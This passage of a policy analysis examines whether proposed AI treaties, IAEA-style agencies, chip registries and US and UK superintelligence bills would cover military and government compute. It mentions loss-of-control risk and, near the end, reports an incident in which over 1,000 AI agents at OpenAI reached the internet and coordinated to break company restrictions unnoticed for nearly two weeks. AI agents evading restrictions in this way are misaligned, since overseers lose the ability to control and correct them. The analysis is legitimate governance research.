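Foreign intelligence services could probably find a site of this size, but finding it would achieve little under a civilian-only regime, because the government would not have broken any commitment and no other state could demand an inspection or an explanation.

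The calculation leaves out most of what a government would need for a successful training run, including experienced staff, good data, up-to-date algorithms, and computing time for experiments and failed runs. Trager and colleagues note that the expertise needed to write safety standards is concentrated in a few private organizations, and the same is probably true of the expertise needed to train the best models. An inexperienced ministry with ten thousand chips might produce a mediocre model.

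But governments could get around these shortages by stealing an existing model and developing it further, and the paper acknowledges that determined states can steal AI systems. More simply, they could hire a leading lab, which would bring its own staff, data and methods. The contractor case therefore matters more than its place at the edge of the definition suggests. If military contracts are exempt, a government can take a project out of the regulated sector by putting it under a military contract, with the same engineers doing the work.

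Finke points out that data and algorithms keep improving under any limit on computing. An exempt site with a fixed number of chips would therefore also become more dangerous each year.

Trager and colleagues give reasons to think governments would want to do this. They expect states to take significant risks in military competition, and suggest that those behind the leaders may have the strongest incentive to neglect safety. They recall that some Manhattan Project scientists believed there was a small chance the first nuclear test would ignite the atmosphere, and the test still went ahead.

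Supporters of a civilian-only regime can reply that partial coverage is still useful. Most people encounter AI through companies' products, and criminals and terrorists are much more likely to misuse a model they can reach online than one kept on a closed military network. Licensing could reduce such misuse even if every army were exempt. Common standards would also ease the pressure on companies to neglect safety to keep up with competitors.

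This reply is good for misuse and ordinary accidents, which happen more often when more people use a system. It is much weaker for loss of control, where a single uncontrolled system might cause a catastrophe. A licensing regime that covers 90% of frontier development may prevent most of the harm it targets, but a ban on superintelligence with the same coverage could fail completely, because someone could build it in the remaining 10%.

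The exemption would be less dangerous if certification required each government to report the total number of its exempt chips, without their locations or uses. Governments might accept this more readily than a full register, and other governments would see a jump from 5,000 chips to 50,000 as a warning that work was moving onto exempt chips. They couldn't verify the total directly, but they could compare it with chip sales.

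### Texts that don't exclude the state

A proposal can impose no requirements on armies even if it does not exclude them. Neither the Conditional AI Safety Treaty nor the framework convention that Villalobos and Maas examine requires states to declare their own chips, though for different reasons.

#### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

*International Agreements on AI Safety*, by Scholefield, Martin and Barten, proposes a treaty that does address state developers. It "would ideally apply" to models from the public and private sectors, "for civilian or military use". The Existential Risk Observatory repeats this sentence in its summary of the treaty and specifies that the proposal targets loss of control. The broad scope suits that focus, since a military model could escape control as easily as a commercial one. But as the word "ideally" indicates, this scope is a hope for the final text,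 and negotiators could exclude military models while keeping the rest.

National AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced models, would set a compute threshold. Developers above it would undergo model tests and audits of their security and management. If the institutes found an unacceptable risk, the state would have to make sure that development paused. The proposal makes no exception for an international research institute, so a body like MAGIC would have to follow the same rules.

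For a military model, the auditor would probably work for the same government as the developer. *International Agreements on AI Safety* notes that an institute may be able to run tests requiring security clearance only on models developed in its own jurisdiction. It expects institutes to recognize one another's results. China would then have to accept an American institute's finding that an American military model was safe, and vice versa, though both governments would have good reason to doubt such findings.

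The treaty requires cloud providers to report how much computing their customers use, but it does not require states to declare their own chips. The providers' reports would reveal a defense ministry's rented computing, at least to a domestic authority, but not an army's own data center. The verification measures might fill part of the gap. They include reports of chip sales and purchases, remote monitoring, and routine or challenge inspections, perhaps by an international institution. If sellers had to report deliveries to government customers, other states could learn roughly how many chips an army had bought.

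#### The framework convention

Villalobos and Maas propose a convention that would combine broad commitments with detailed rules on points where states already agree. It could prohibit developing certain highly advanced systems, such as those at risk of pursuing goals their developers didn't intend. An international institution would verify compliance from the start. Their paper contains no clause on state or military developers and no duty to declare chips.

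This is an omission rather than an explicit exclusion, and Villalobos and Maas seem to dislike explicit exclusions. They criticize the Council of Europe's convention for its exceptions, including those for national security and national defense, which they say leave "significant regulatory gaps". They hope their own convention would avoid many such weaknesses. Yet Villalobos also co-wrote the certification proposal, which leaves out military AI. The two positions are compatible if civilian rules are a first step, but they suggest different approaches to a permanent treaty.

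If a convention forbids its parties to develop a certain kind of AI and makes no exceptions, the ban covers their armies by default. If it excludes national defense, the parties would have to amend it or conclude another agreement to cover their armies. This default applies only to duties that fall on the state itself, not where a text merely tells governments to regulate "developers".

Villalobos and Maas would list the later protocols in the convention and oblige states to negotiate them, perhaps by set deadlines. One protocol could cover government-owned compute, although Villalobos and Maas don't suggest this. It might take years to follow the convention. The Kyoto Protocol entered into force 11 years after the UN climate convention, and the Paris Agreement 22 years after it, although the Montreal Protocol entered into force only four months after its parent convention on the ozone layer.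 Villalobos and Maas also warn that a state can join a convention and then refuse to join its protocols. The governments with the most military chips could therefore accept the general commitments and never agree to count the chips they own.

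## Agencies modeled on the IAEA and the states they would inspect

A framework convention can postpone the question of military chips to a later protocol. A call for "an IAEA for AI" also leaves undecided how those chips would be treated, because the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects some countries far more thoroughly than others. The agency carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, according to the Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) at Uppsala University, but it doesn't count American, Russian or Chinese warheads. An AI agency modeled on it might never visit the data centers of the strongest militaries.

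### How nuclear inspections divide states

The division comes from the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968. The treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had built and exploded a nuclear device before January 1, 1967. Only the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China qualify. Every other party is a non-nuclear-weapon state.

Those other parties promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, and they accept IAEA safeguards on all nuclear material in all their peaceful activities. Each gives the agency an inventory of its material and then reports changes. Inspectors check the accounts with measurements and samples, and use seals and cameras to monitor the material between visits. The safeguards cover activities on a state's territory, under its jurisdiction or "under its control anywhere", which is broader than the MIRI draft's "jurisdiction".

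The five weapon states have no such duty under the NPT. Each has instead made a voluntary offer, giving the IAEA a list of civilian facilities from which the agency chooses some to inspect. The lists exclude weapons plants. *Local Detours on a Narrow Path* mentions, in a passage on China's civilian nuclear sector, that the IAEA conducts inspections there. President Lyndon Johnson made the first such offer in 1967, partly because West Germany, Japan and others had complained that safeguards would burden only their industries. He excluded facilities with direct significance for national security.

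Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, warn that the IAEA is a misleading example to cite as proof that states will accept intrusive inspection, because the great powers designed the system mainly for other states.

### How the chemical convention treats everyone alike

The Chemical Weapons Convention applies the same rules to every party. Within 30 days of joining, each must declare whether it owns or possesses chemical weapons and whether there are any in places under its jurisdiction or control. A party that has them must list the location, quantity and contents of each store and submit a plan for destroying them. Every party must also declare any chemical weapons production facility it has had since 1946.

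Eight states declared chemical weapons stockpiles. Russia and the United States had by far the largest, and the United States destroyed the last of the declared weapons in 2023. One of the eight asked for confidentiality, so the inspectorate's public reports call it only "a State Party". This is a useful precedent for intelligence services because it shows that a state can declare a site to inspectors without disclosing it publicly.

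The convention still allows some military work. A party may keep up to one tonne of the most dangerous agents for purposes such as research and protection against chemical attack, if it declares them.

Giving every state the same duties doesn't guarantee honest declarations. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and declared an arsenal, but inspectors spent years afterward finding gaps in its declaration.

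### The two models applied to data centers

Suppose Country A is a leading AI power with commercial data centers and a military data center that holds 10,000 H100s. Country B has commercial data centers and a national laboratory, but no military data center. A treaty that copied the NPT would also need a cutoff date, so suppose A trained a frontier model before that date and B did not.

| | Nuclear model | Chemical model |
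|---|---|---|
| Country A, with a large military data center | Offers a list of commercial data centers and leaves the military one off | Declares the military data center, including its location and chips, and admits inspectors |
| Country B, without one | Declares all AI chips in peaceful use, including the laboratory's, and promises not to build the most powerful systems | Declares that it has no military data center, and reports its other sites under the same rules as A |

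The chemical model needs one adjustment because parties had to destroy their chemical weapons, whereas a military data center has many lawful uses and few proposals would make A scrap its chips. The closest parallel is the one-tonne allowance. Under a similar rule, A could keep the site if it declared the facility and let inspectors confirm what the chips were doing.

Copying the nuclear model could also leave a gap in inspections if B later built its own military data center. NPT safeguards apply to peaceful activities. The IAEA's model agreement lets a non-nuclear-weapon state withdraw material from safeguards for a military use other than explosives, such as submarine fuel, after it makes arrangements with the agency. This exception does limited damage because armed forces have few such uses for nuclear material. But armies use AI for translation, logistics, intelligence analysis and much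 else that no draft would prohibit. If an AI treaty borrowed the word "peaceful", B could claim that its army's chips were outside the inspection system as long as they weren't training a banned model, and inspectors would have no way to check whether they were.

The treaty that founds an AI agency might not settle which government facilities it can inspect. The notes to the treaty draft on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* point out that the NPT doesn't contain the details of nuclear inspections, which each country agreed separately with the IAEA. If an AI agency worked this way, a powerful government could sign a broadly worded treaty and then bargain for a military exception in its own inspection agreement.

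### OpenAI's "any effort"

In May 2023, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then leaders of OpenAI, called for something like an IAEA in a short post titled *Governance of superintelligence*. They wanted "any effort" above a threshold of capability, or of resources such as compute, to be subject to an international authority that could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards, and restrict deployment.

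The post's wording applies to any "effort", which includes government projects, so it covers military compute without mentioning it. The stated reason is existential risk, which doesn't depend on who runs the project. But the post doesn't require anyone to declare chips and suggests only that tracking compute and energy use would help. It is also clearer about companies than about governments. Companies would first adopt parts of the system voluntarily, and individual countries would then implement it. If a country did so by regulating its companies, government laboratories could remain outside the system.

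*Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September Altman told the council no level of catastrophic AI risk was acceptable and called for global standards. Taken literally, his position rules out exempting an army whose model could cause a catastrophe.

### Belfield's agency and chip agreement

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes an International AI Agency, modeled on the IAEA, to set standards, monitor compliance and share AI's benefits. It would monitor particular companies and data centers, whereas the civilian organization that Trager, Harack and colleagues proposed would certify countries.

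Belfield wants the monitoring to grow gradually. The agency would first compare what companies publish with what regulators and outside auditors find. It could then send cryptographic queries to chips to learn whether they were busy, without learning what they were computing. On-site inspection would come last and only at the largest clusters, where inspectors might check randomly chosen racks for tampering. Belfield notes that the IAEA's model agreement on inspections came 13 years after the IAEA was founded.

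A separate Secure Chips Agreement would pressure states to join. Its members would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state that didn't meet the agency's standards. They would also keep a registry that tracked each advanced chip from the factory to the data center to its destruction. Chip makers and sellers would report transfers. Belfield thinks the registry could start with reports from six companies: NVIDIA, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.

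Companies would therefore make most of the declarations. Governments would share only limited, aggregated information about data centers and cloud computing jobs in their jurisdictions. Belfield's plans for the agency and the chip agreement contain no rule including or exempting military data centers. The registry could still reveal one, since a seller would report a delivery to an army the same way as one to a bank. But a defense ministry would probably ask for an exception, and the design has no rule on whether the other members should grant it.

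Belfield focuses on companies because of the resources he assumes training will require. He expects that training runs could reach 2 × 10^29 FLOP by 2030, which would take tens of millions of H100-equivalents and five gigawatts of power. Regulators could then concentrate on five to ten of the world's largest companies. He uses 10^26 FLOP as the current threshold for scrutiny and expects governments to raise it over time.

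A rising threshold would gradually exempt smaller government sites from monitoring. On the usual assumptions, Country A's 10,000 H100s would take 117 days to reach 10^26 FLOP, which would give the agency a reason to monitor them, but about 640 years to reach 2 × 10^29 FLOP. Exempting such a site is sensible only if better algorithms don't keep reducing the amount of computing needed for a dangerous model.

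#### A state project under inspection

In the last part of his paper, Belfield proposes that the US government become a developer of frontier AI through a joint project with its allies and leading companies, in which it would be the main decision-maker. If the project went well, the remaining private and national projects could join it, and chip makers might eventually sell their best chips only to the project.

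The International AI Agency could oversee this project and the organizations licensed to use its models. Belfield would therefore allow inspection of the world's most important computing cluster even though a government led the work. His comparison of possible developers also gives a reason to inspect state projects. He ranks a purely national project best for security but worst for misuse and the risk of conflict, and notes that one country could hide the start of a training run more easily than a coalition could.

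But the inspectors would probably come from friendly countries. Belfield thinks an agency is more likely to exclude China than to include it, because of general antagonism between the two powers, Chinese objections to export controls, and Western fears of espionage. The joint project could send China redacted safety results, which is much less than a right to inspect.

The chip agreement is unequal in a similar way. It would put pressure on most armies, since advanced chips go out of date within a few years and need replacing. Belfield says the key companies are based in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Those governments could cut off Country B if it broke the rules. If the United States hid a military data center, its partners would have to withhold their own products from an ally that many of them depend on for defense.

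### Chips for Peace

In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (2024), a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI who previously worked at OpenAI, proposes a lighter arrangement led by the United States and its democratic allies. Members would commit to regulating frontier AI at home, sharing its benefits with poorer members, and keeping the most dangerous systems away from nonmembers, mainly by controlling exports of chips and cloud computing.

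Each state would write common standards into its own law. Experts from a central organization could inspect or evaluate how well it had done so, and other members could review it, as the IAEA and the Financial Action Task Force already allow. Influential members would also use intelligence and diplomacy to catch lapses. A state that failed to implement the standards could lose its membership and access to frontier hardware and software.

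The safety standards would apply to "any frontier AI systems developed or deployed within their jurisdiction", which includes a government's own. But to find those systems, O'Keefe would have regulators monitor large computing providers and the companies that use them, which would miss an army's own data center. States wouldn't have to declare such a data center to the organization or to one another.

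O'Keefe acknowledges this limit more directly than most, writing that the plan probably works best if private companies do most frontier development and governments regulate them in good faith. National security could lead states to contract for frontier systems, modify them or build their own, and he says it may be harder to ask governments to regulate this work than to regulate companies. He adds that governments may also go easy on their national champions. He offers no solution, but acknowledging the problem is more useful than including a general clause that appears to cover armies but provides no way to check them.

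The five test cases bring out the difference between tracking chips and supervising developers.

| Case | Belfield's proposals | Chips for Peace |
|---|---|---|
| A national laboratory's supercomputer | Sellers report the chips to the registry | The standards apply, but the state regulates itself |
| A classified intelligence data center | Sellers report the chips, unless the state obtains an exception | The same, with less chance that outsiders would notice |
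| Commercial cloud capacity that a defense ministry rents | The provider reports the data center, and also the job if it is large and the customer is foreign | Monitoring of the provider should reveal the ministry's use |
| A private lab training a model under military contract | The lab notifies its own government of a frontier run | The standards apply, but the government may be lenient |
| A state-owned company's data center abroad | The host can buy advanced chips only if it complies | The host regulates it, if it is a member |

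In the contractor case, the government that receives the report is also the customer. Other states would learn about the run only if that government told them or the agency checked for itself.

### The argument over unequal duties

The most powerful states may refuse to join an AI agency unless it exempts their military data centers, while other states may refuse to join if it does. Nuclear history suggests that the great powers' refusal is the bigger obstacle. More than 180 states joined the NPT as non-nuclear-weapon states, accepting mandatory inspections from which the five recognized nuclear powers are exempt. India refused to join, calling the treaty discriminatory, and Pakistan and Israel also stayed out.

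Emery-Xu and colleagues explain why most smaller states accepted nuclear nonproliferation. Many could rely on a great power's protection, and building their own weapons might have started a local arms race that left them less safe. They also received help with civilian nuclear energy. An AI agency could offer comparable rewards. O'Keefe suggests subsidized access to frontier models, dedicated computing capacity and cash, though he warns that a state might take shared chips or models and then leave the agreement.

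Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, model this kind of bargain in a technology race, where the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards of winning are high, the two can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too small nor too large. A laggard that is close behind may prefer to try to win, and a leader that is far ahead has little reason to share its discoveries. China, for example, would be unlikely to accept such a bargain from the United States if it believed it could catch up. The two countries would more plausibly agree to exempt both their armies and ask everyone else to accept inspection.

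Resentment can also spread from one treaty to another. Egypt has never joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, citing Israel's refusal to join the NPT. Belfield expects a similar complaint about his chip agreement, which critics might say unfairly divides states that are allowed a dangerous capability from states that are not. He mentions the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as large importers that could object. He replies that American export controls already restrict who can buy chips, and that his agreement would at least give excluded countries a way to regain access. This is a fair answer to China, which currently has the least to lose, but it will not satisfy a country that can buy chips freely now.

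#### What the exemption would protect against

Unequal duties make more sense if the main danger is AI getting into the wrong hands than if it is humans losing control of AI. Technology leaders warned of both at the UN in September 2026, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026). If the wrong hands are the main worry, it is reasonable to keep frontier AI within a small group of careful states, including their armies. But the leading states are the most likely to cause a loss of control, so a regime that exempted their armies would monitor the countries that posed the least risk of it.

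The great powers have made an exemption of this kind before. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, an article for War on the Rocks, recounts the 1963 talks on banning all nuclear tests. Seismologists couldn't always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year, while the Soviet Union offered three. The talks on a complete ban failed, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the one category that needed intrusive verification. Both countries then carried out hundreds of underground tests. The treaty was still worth having because it greatly reduced radioactive fallout, but it did little to slow weapons development. An AI treaty that left out military data centers because they were hard to inspect could have similar results.

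Martin and Kelly argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (2026) that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026), they add that states can constrain the development and deployment of frontier AI in ways that allow verification, reporting and independent audit.

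A military exemption undermines this reasoning if the race is between governments. Suppose each government prefers mutual restraint to a mutual race but would race if it expected the other to. If a treaty restrains only companies, each government learns little about its rival's army from the rival's compliance, so it has nearly as much reason to race as before. Including military compute in the reports and audits would solve this, provided that the government being audited didn't choose the auditor.

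Some strategists think leading states shouldn't accept any limits on AI. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, start from the premise that AI can greatly increase a state's power, which is why the United States and China are investing so much in it. An exemption for military compute wouldn't satisfy these strategists, because commercial AI adds to national power too, but it might win over governments that accept limits on their companies and want to keep a military advantage.

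A middle course is to require the same declarations from every state but allow inspections to differ. Country A would report its military data center to the agency on the same terms as everyone else, but inspectors there would follow managed access rules. The MIRI draft comes close to this, although it gives states unequal power over decisions, since the United States and China would control its Executive Council. Johnson's 1967 offer is a more modest precedent. It addressed the complaint about commercial disadvantage without opening any weapons plants to inspection. An AI agency with the same limits would be fair to companies but would learn nothing about military data centers.

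### Non-proliferation, verified limits and monopoly

Emery-Xu and colleagues compare three kinds of agreement that could affect armies as well as companies. They would treat military data centers as follows.

| Regime | A leading state's military data center | Another state's military data center |
|---|---|---|
| Non-proliferation | Continues, with little disclosure | Can't get the most advanced technology |
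| Verified limits | Continues below a limit, under monitoring | The same |
| International monopoly | Can't do frontier work | The same |

Non-proliferation is the easiest to establish, because it protects the position of the states whose consent matters most. Governments can track chips across borders without monitoring activity inside one another's facilities. Members of the leading group might disclose only general information, such as their military doctrines.

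Whether non-proliferation would be enough depends on how the risks develop. Once the United States and the Soviet Union could each survive an attack and strike back, another warhead added little, so they could agree on limits. If AI developers learn to control advanced systems and gain little from taking further risks, a small group of states might manage the technology safely. But if each more powerful system brings a large advantage, the leading states will keep taking risks. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that non-proliferation would then be insufficient, since having fewer competitors would only delay disaster.

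Verified limits would address that danger by restraining the leading states too. In the strongest version, nobody could start a large training run without an international body's permission. Inspectors would have to discover cheating early enough for other states to stop it before it changed the balance of power.

For plutonium and highly enriched uranium that a state could quickly turn into a bomb, the IAEA aims to detect a diversion within about a month. If an AI agency inspected sites monthly, a site with more than about 39,000 H100s could, on the usual assumptions, perform 10^26 FLOP between visits. Fewer than 400 chips would be enough to reach MIRI's prohibited level of 10^24. An AI agency would therefore need continuous monitoring like the MIRI draft's, including at military sites, whereas the IAEA can often rely on periodic visits.

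Emery-Xu and colleagues doubt that technology can solve all the problems of verification. *Verification for International AI Governance* is more optimistic, finding that states could verify many AI agreements without speculative advances, even under pessimistic technical and political assumptions. Existing hardware would be enough for some of these agreements, while others would need major investment. This weakens the technical objection, but a government could still refuse to open its data centers.

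States have less reason to hide their chips than to hide some military assets. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that counting explosives doesn't make them less useful, whereas a cyberweapon loses most of its value once an opponent knows about it. Chips are like explosives in this respect, because a country's 10,000 H100s would compute just as fast after it declared them, even if it had good reason to hide the programs they ran.

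#### Giving up a technology that has no substitute

The most serious political objection to verified limits is historical. Emery-Xu and colleagues looked at arms control treaties since the mid-nineteenth century and found no clear case of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. They explain the apparent exceptions in this way:

- The Biological Weapons Convention banned weapons that could harm the side using them, and the major powers already had nuclear weapons. It contains no verification system, and the Soviet Union violated it.
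- The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit when they had little military value. It limited deployment, which is easier to observe and reverse than development.
- The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defenses that didn't yet work well. The United States withdrew once they looked more promising.

If they are right, governments will not limit military AI unless something else can do the same job.

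*The AI Regulator's Dilemma* recounts that under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles, the United States destroyed 846, and both accepted on-site inspections. Inspectors also kept a permanent watch outside one missile plant in each country. Great powers will therefore sometimes let rivals inspect their military facilities, and Emery-Xu and colleagues understate this when they write that great powers haven't submitted to monitoring as invasive as the IAEA's. But the treaty supports their narrower point about substitutes, because both sides kept long-range missiles and submarines that could hit the same targets. The Chemical Weapons Convention also supports that point, since Russia and the United States gave up their chemical arsenals while keeping nuclear ones.

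In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the leading naval powers agreed to limit battleships, even though these were then the main measure of naval strength. However, the treaty had no inspections, navies put more effort into cruisers, and Japan abandoned the limits in the 1930s.

The historical pattern is therefore fairly strong, but its implications for AI depend on what a treaty asks governments to give up. Nothing else can replace AI as a whole, but a ban limited to superintelligence would leave armies with their existing AI and other weapons, which could partly substitute for it. Governments also valued biological weapons less because they couldn't be sure of controlling the effects. Leaders would have the same reason to give up superintelligence if they doubted they could use it safely. The record suggests that they wouldn't give up the most powerful technology ever built if they expected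 to control it.

#### An international monopoly

A monopoly would give a single organization control of frontier AI, as the earlier MAGIC proposal would. Emery-Xu and colleagues trace the idea to the Acheson–Lilienthal Report of 1946, an American plan for the international control of atomic energy. The report concluded that inspection alone could not provide security while rival nations ran their own programs, so it proposed that an international authority own and operate the dangerous facilities.

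An international monopoly on frontier AI would simplify the treatment of government-owned compute. Country A couldn't argue that its army's large training runs were lawful, because no national body could lawfully do frontier work. Emery-Xu and colleagues think a monopoly would need less invasive monitoring than verified limits, because a small secret project would have little chance of catching up if the organization were far enough ahead. Countries would lose sovereignty, however, and Country A would have more to give up than Country B. Emery-Xu and colleagues think it is too early to say which of the three regimes is most feasible.

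The order in which states gave up weapons and data centers would matter as much as the final arrangement. When the United States took a version of the 1946 plan to the UN, it proposed to keep its atomic bombs until international control was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and the plan failed. An AI monopoly would face the same dispute over which government would switch off its military data centers first, and neither government could settle it without knowing what the other had.

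## Calls and bills to ban superintelligence, and whether they bind the state

Many campaigners and some legislators want to outlaw superintelligence itself, which would avoid the problem of locating data centers to inspect. Such a ban can fit in one sentence, needs no inventory of hardware, and can attract people who disagree about the rest of a treaty. But a ban that doesn't mention governments may not apply to them. Even if it does, other countries may be unable to tell whether a government is obeying it.

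### What the campaigns ask of governments

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published the Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The ban would last until there was strong public support for the work and broad scientific consensus that it would be safe and controllable. Senator Bernie Sanders later quoted the demand in his office's *AI Data Center Moratorium*, a bill to halt construction of new AI data centers.

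On its face, the demand covers armies as well as companies, because it doesn't single out any kind of developer. A secret state project would also struggle to meet the conditions for lifting the ban, because scientists can't agree that a project is safe if they don't know it exists. But the signatories don't ask governments to promise anything about their own laboratories, and the statement's introduction mentions only companies as potential developers of superintelligence.

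The institute's open letter of March 2023 was stronger on verification. Its signatories wanted a "public and verifiable" six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and they wanted it to "include all key actors". A government that secretly trained such a system would plainly have broken that pause. But the signatories addressed the letter to AI labs and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs didn't stop.

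ControlAI, the campaign group that published *A Narrow Path*, wants national laws and an international agreement. Its founder argues in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) that governments should act now instead of waiting for another warning shot. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that on September 11, ControlAI published a letter in which more than 70 British MPs and peers asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support a bill to ban superintelligence and to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to pursue an international agreement.

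Both requests ask the government to legislate and negotiate, but neither addresses the government as a possible developer. The 2023 draft treaty by Miotti and Wasil was more explicit, banning "civilian or military" development. A short demand is easier for politicians from several parties to sign, but whoever drafts the resulting law will have to decide whether to restore the words "civilian or military".

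### The American bill

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 23, 2026. Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary, state that "no person or entity" may develop or deploy superintelligence. They define it in two ways:

- a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so
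- a system capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government

The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the pause would cover systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. On the usual assumptions, a government site with 5,000 H100s would reach that total in 23 days.

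The bill also bars any person from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of six "precursor" traits, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). The first is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Others include deceiving humans and helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

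Governments would care about these traits long before anyone built superintelligence. One is the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers, which a military cyber unit would want in a model. The sponsors believe today's models can already do this, so if the ban applied to federal agencies, it could require some of them to give up systems they already had. Reason objects that the bill would outlaw current AI because of what later AI might do, and a defense ministry could make the same complaint.

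### Whether "person" includes an agency

The sponsors' summary doesn't mention federal agencies. It neither exempts defense work nor requires any agency to report its chips. An exemption could appear in the bill's definitions, which the summary doesn't reproduce in full. Whether the bill binds federal agencies depends largely on how it defines "person", because American courts presume that the word does not include the government unless Congress indicates otherwise. In *Return Mail v. Postal Service* (2019), the Supreme Court held that the Postal Service was not a "person" entitled to challenge a patent through certain Patent Office proceedings.

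The presumption that a statute's general words do not bind the government has limits. In *Nardone v. United States* (1937), the Court held that a law under which "no person" could intercept and disclose telephone calls applied to federal agents. It reasoned that the presumption mainly protects the government's established powers and prevents absurd results, such as penalizing a police officer for speeding after a criminal. Supporters of the AI bill could argue that a ban meant to save humanity makes little sense if it exempts the army. The government could reply that the presumption protects weapons development because it is one of the government's oldest powers.

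The government would probably win this argument unless the definition mentions agencies. "Entity" is a broader word than "person", but the summary's penalty for entities is the "corporate death penalty", which can't apply to the Department of Defense. After the pause, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the new department. Companies would submit plans before development and get final approval before releasing a system to the public. An intelligence agency isn't a company, and it wouldn't release a classified model to the public.

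The sponsors' reasons also concern companies. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a press release from his office, Sen. Bernie Sanders objects to leaving humanity's future to "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs". The release cites promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop development if it became unsafe. It also describes an incident that became known in July, in which more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI got onto the internet and coordinated to break the company's restrictions, and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice.

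That incident is a good reason to cover governments too. A military laboratory using similar agents could lose track of them in the same way, and fewer outsiders would be able to find out.

Sanders and Casar compare the 20-year maximum prison sentence they propose with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The Atomic Energy Act defines "person" to include government agencies, except the one responsible for the nuclear weapons program, and an AI law could use a similar definition to bind the government. But the act also authorizes the government to make atomic bombs while prohibiting private ones, so an AI law that followed it completely would ban private superintelligence and leave room for a federal project.

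The outcomes of the five test cases depend heavily on the definition. The table covers the ban on precursor traits because that ban expressly applies to possession and funding.

| Case | If "person" excludes federal agencies | If "person" includes them |
|---|---|---|
| A national laboratory's supercomputer | Covers the contractor or university that operates the laboratory, as most US ones have, but not the department that owns it | Covers both |
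| A classified intelligence data center | Covers only the contractors who work there | Covers the agency as well |
| Commercial cloud capacity that a defense ministry rents | May cover the provider, if hosting a model counts as possessing it | Covers the ministry as well |
| A private lab training a model under military contract | Covers the lab | Covers the lab and the agency that funds it |
| A state-owned company's data center abroad | Unclear, because the summary doesn't specify whether the ban applies abroad | Unclear for the same reason |

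Under the narrower definition, the private lab would commit a crime by building the model, but its customer, the agency, could legally hire the lab's engineers as federal employees and have them build it in a government data center.

Even if the bill covered federal agencies, enforcing it against them would still be a problem. Federal prosecutors would have to charge officials who might be following the president's orders, and the president can pardon federal crimes. The new department, which would monitor frontier systems "at all stages of the lifecycle", would also answer to the president. If the bill allowed agencies to classify their systems, the department's inspectors might not know which ones to examine.

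The bill would have even less effect on other countries' armies. It would commit the United States to seek international agreements against superintelligence and to use export controls and coordination with allies. The new department would work with the State Department on these efforts, but the summary doesn't give terms for an agreement, such as a list of each government's data centers. The same day, Representative Ro Khanna called for an agreement with China on basic inspections and safety standards.

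President Donald Trump has shown little interest in such limits. Roll Call reports that at the UN that week he repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI and said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". If he believes that, he has a strong reason to want an exemption for the government's own work.

Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, says the bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, and it will lapse if it hasn't passed by January 2027. Casar said in November that he wanted the next Congress to prioritize a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs better AI. A narrower bill might attract some Republicans, but its sponsors would also have to decide whether it applies to federal laboratories.

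### The British bill

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Bill on September 8, 2026. It would prohibit "the development, deployment and operation of artificial superintelligence systems". The ban on "operation" would cover a ministry that ran a system somebody else had built, if the law applied to ministries.

British courts apply a stricter version of the American presumption. An act of Parliament binds the Crown, which includes government departments and the armed forces, only if it does so expressly or by necessary implication. In 2017 the UK Supreme Court ruled that the smoking ban in the Health Act 2006 didn't apply in state-run prisons, because the act didn't bind the Crown. If the courts read a superintelligence ban the same way, the Ministry of Defence could still lawfully build superintelligence.

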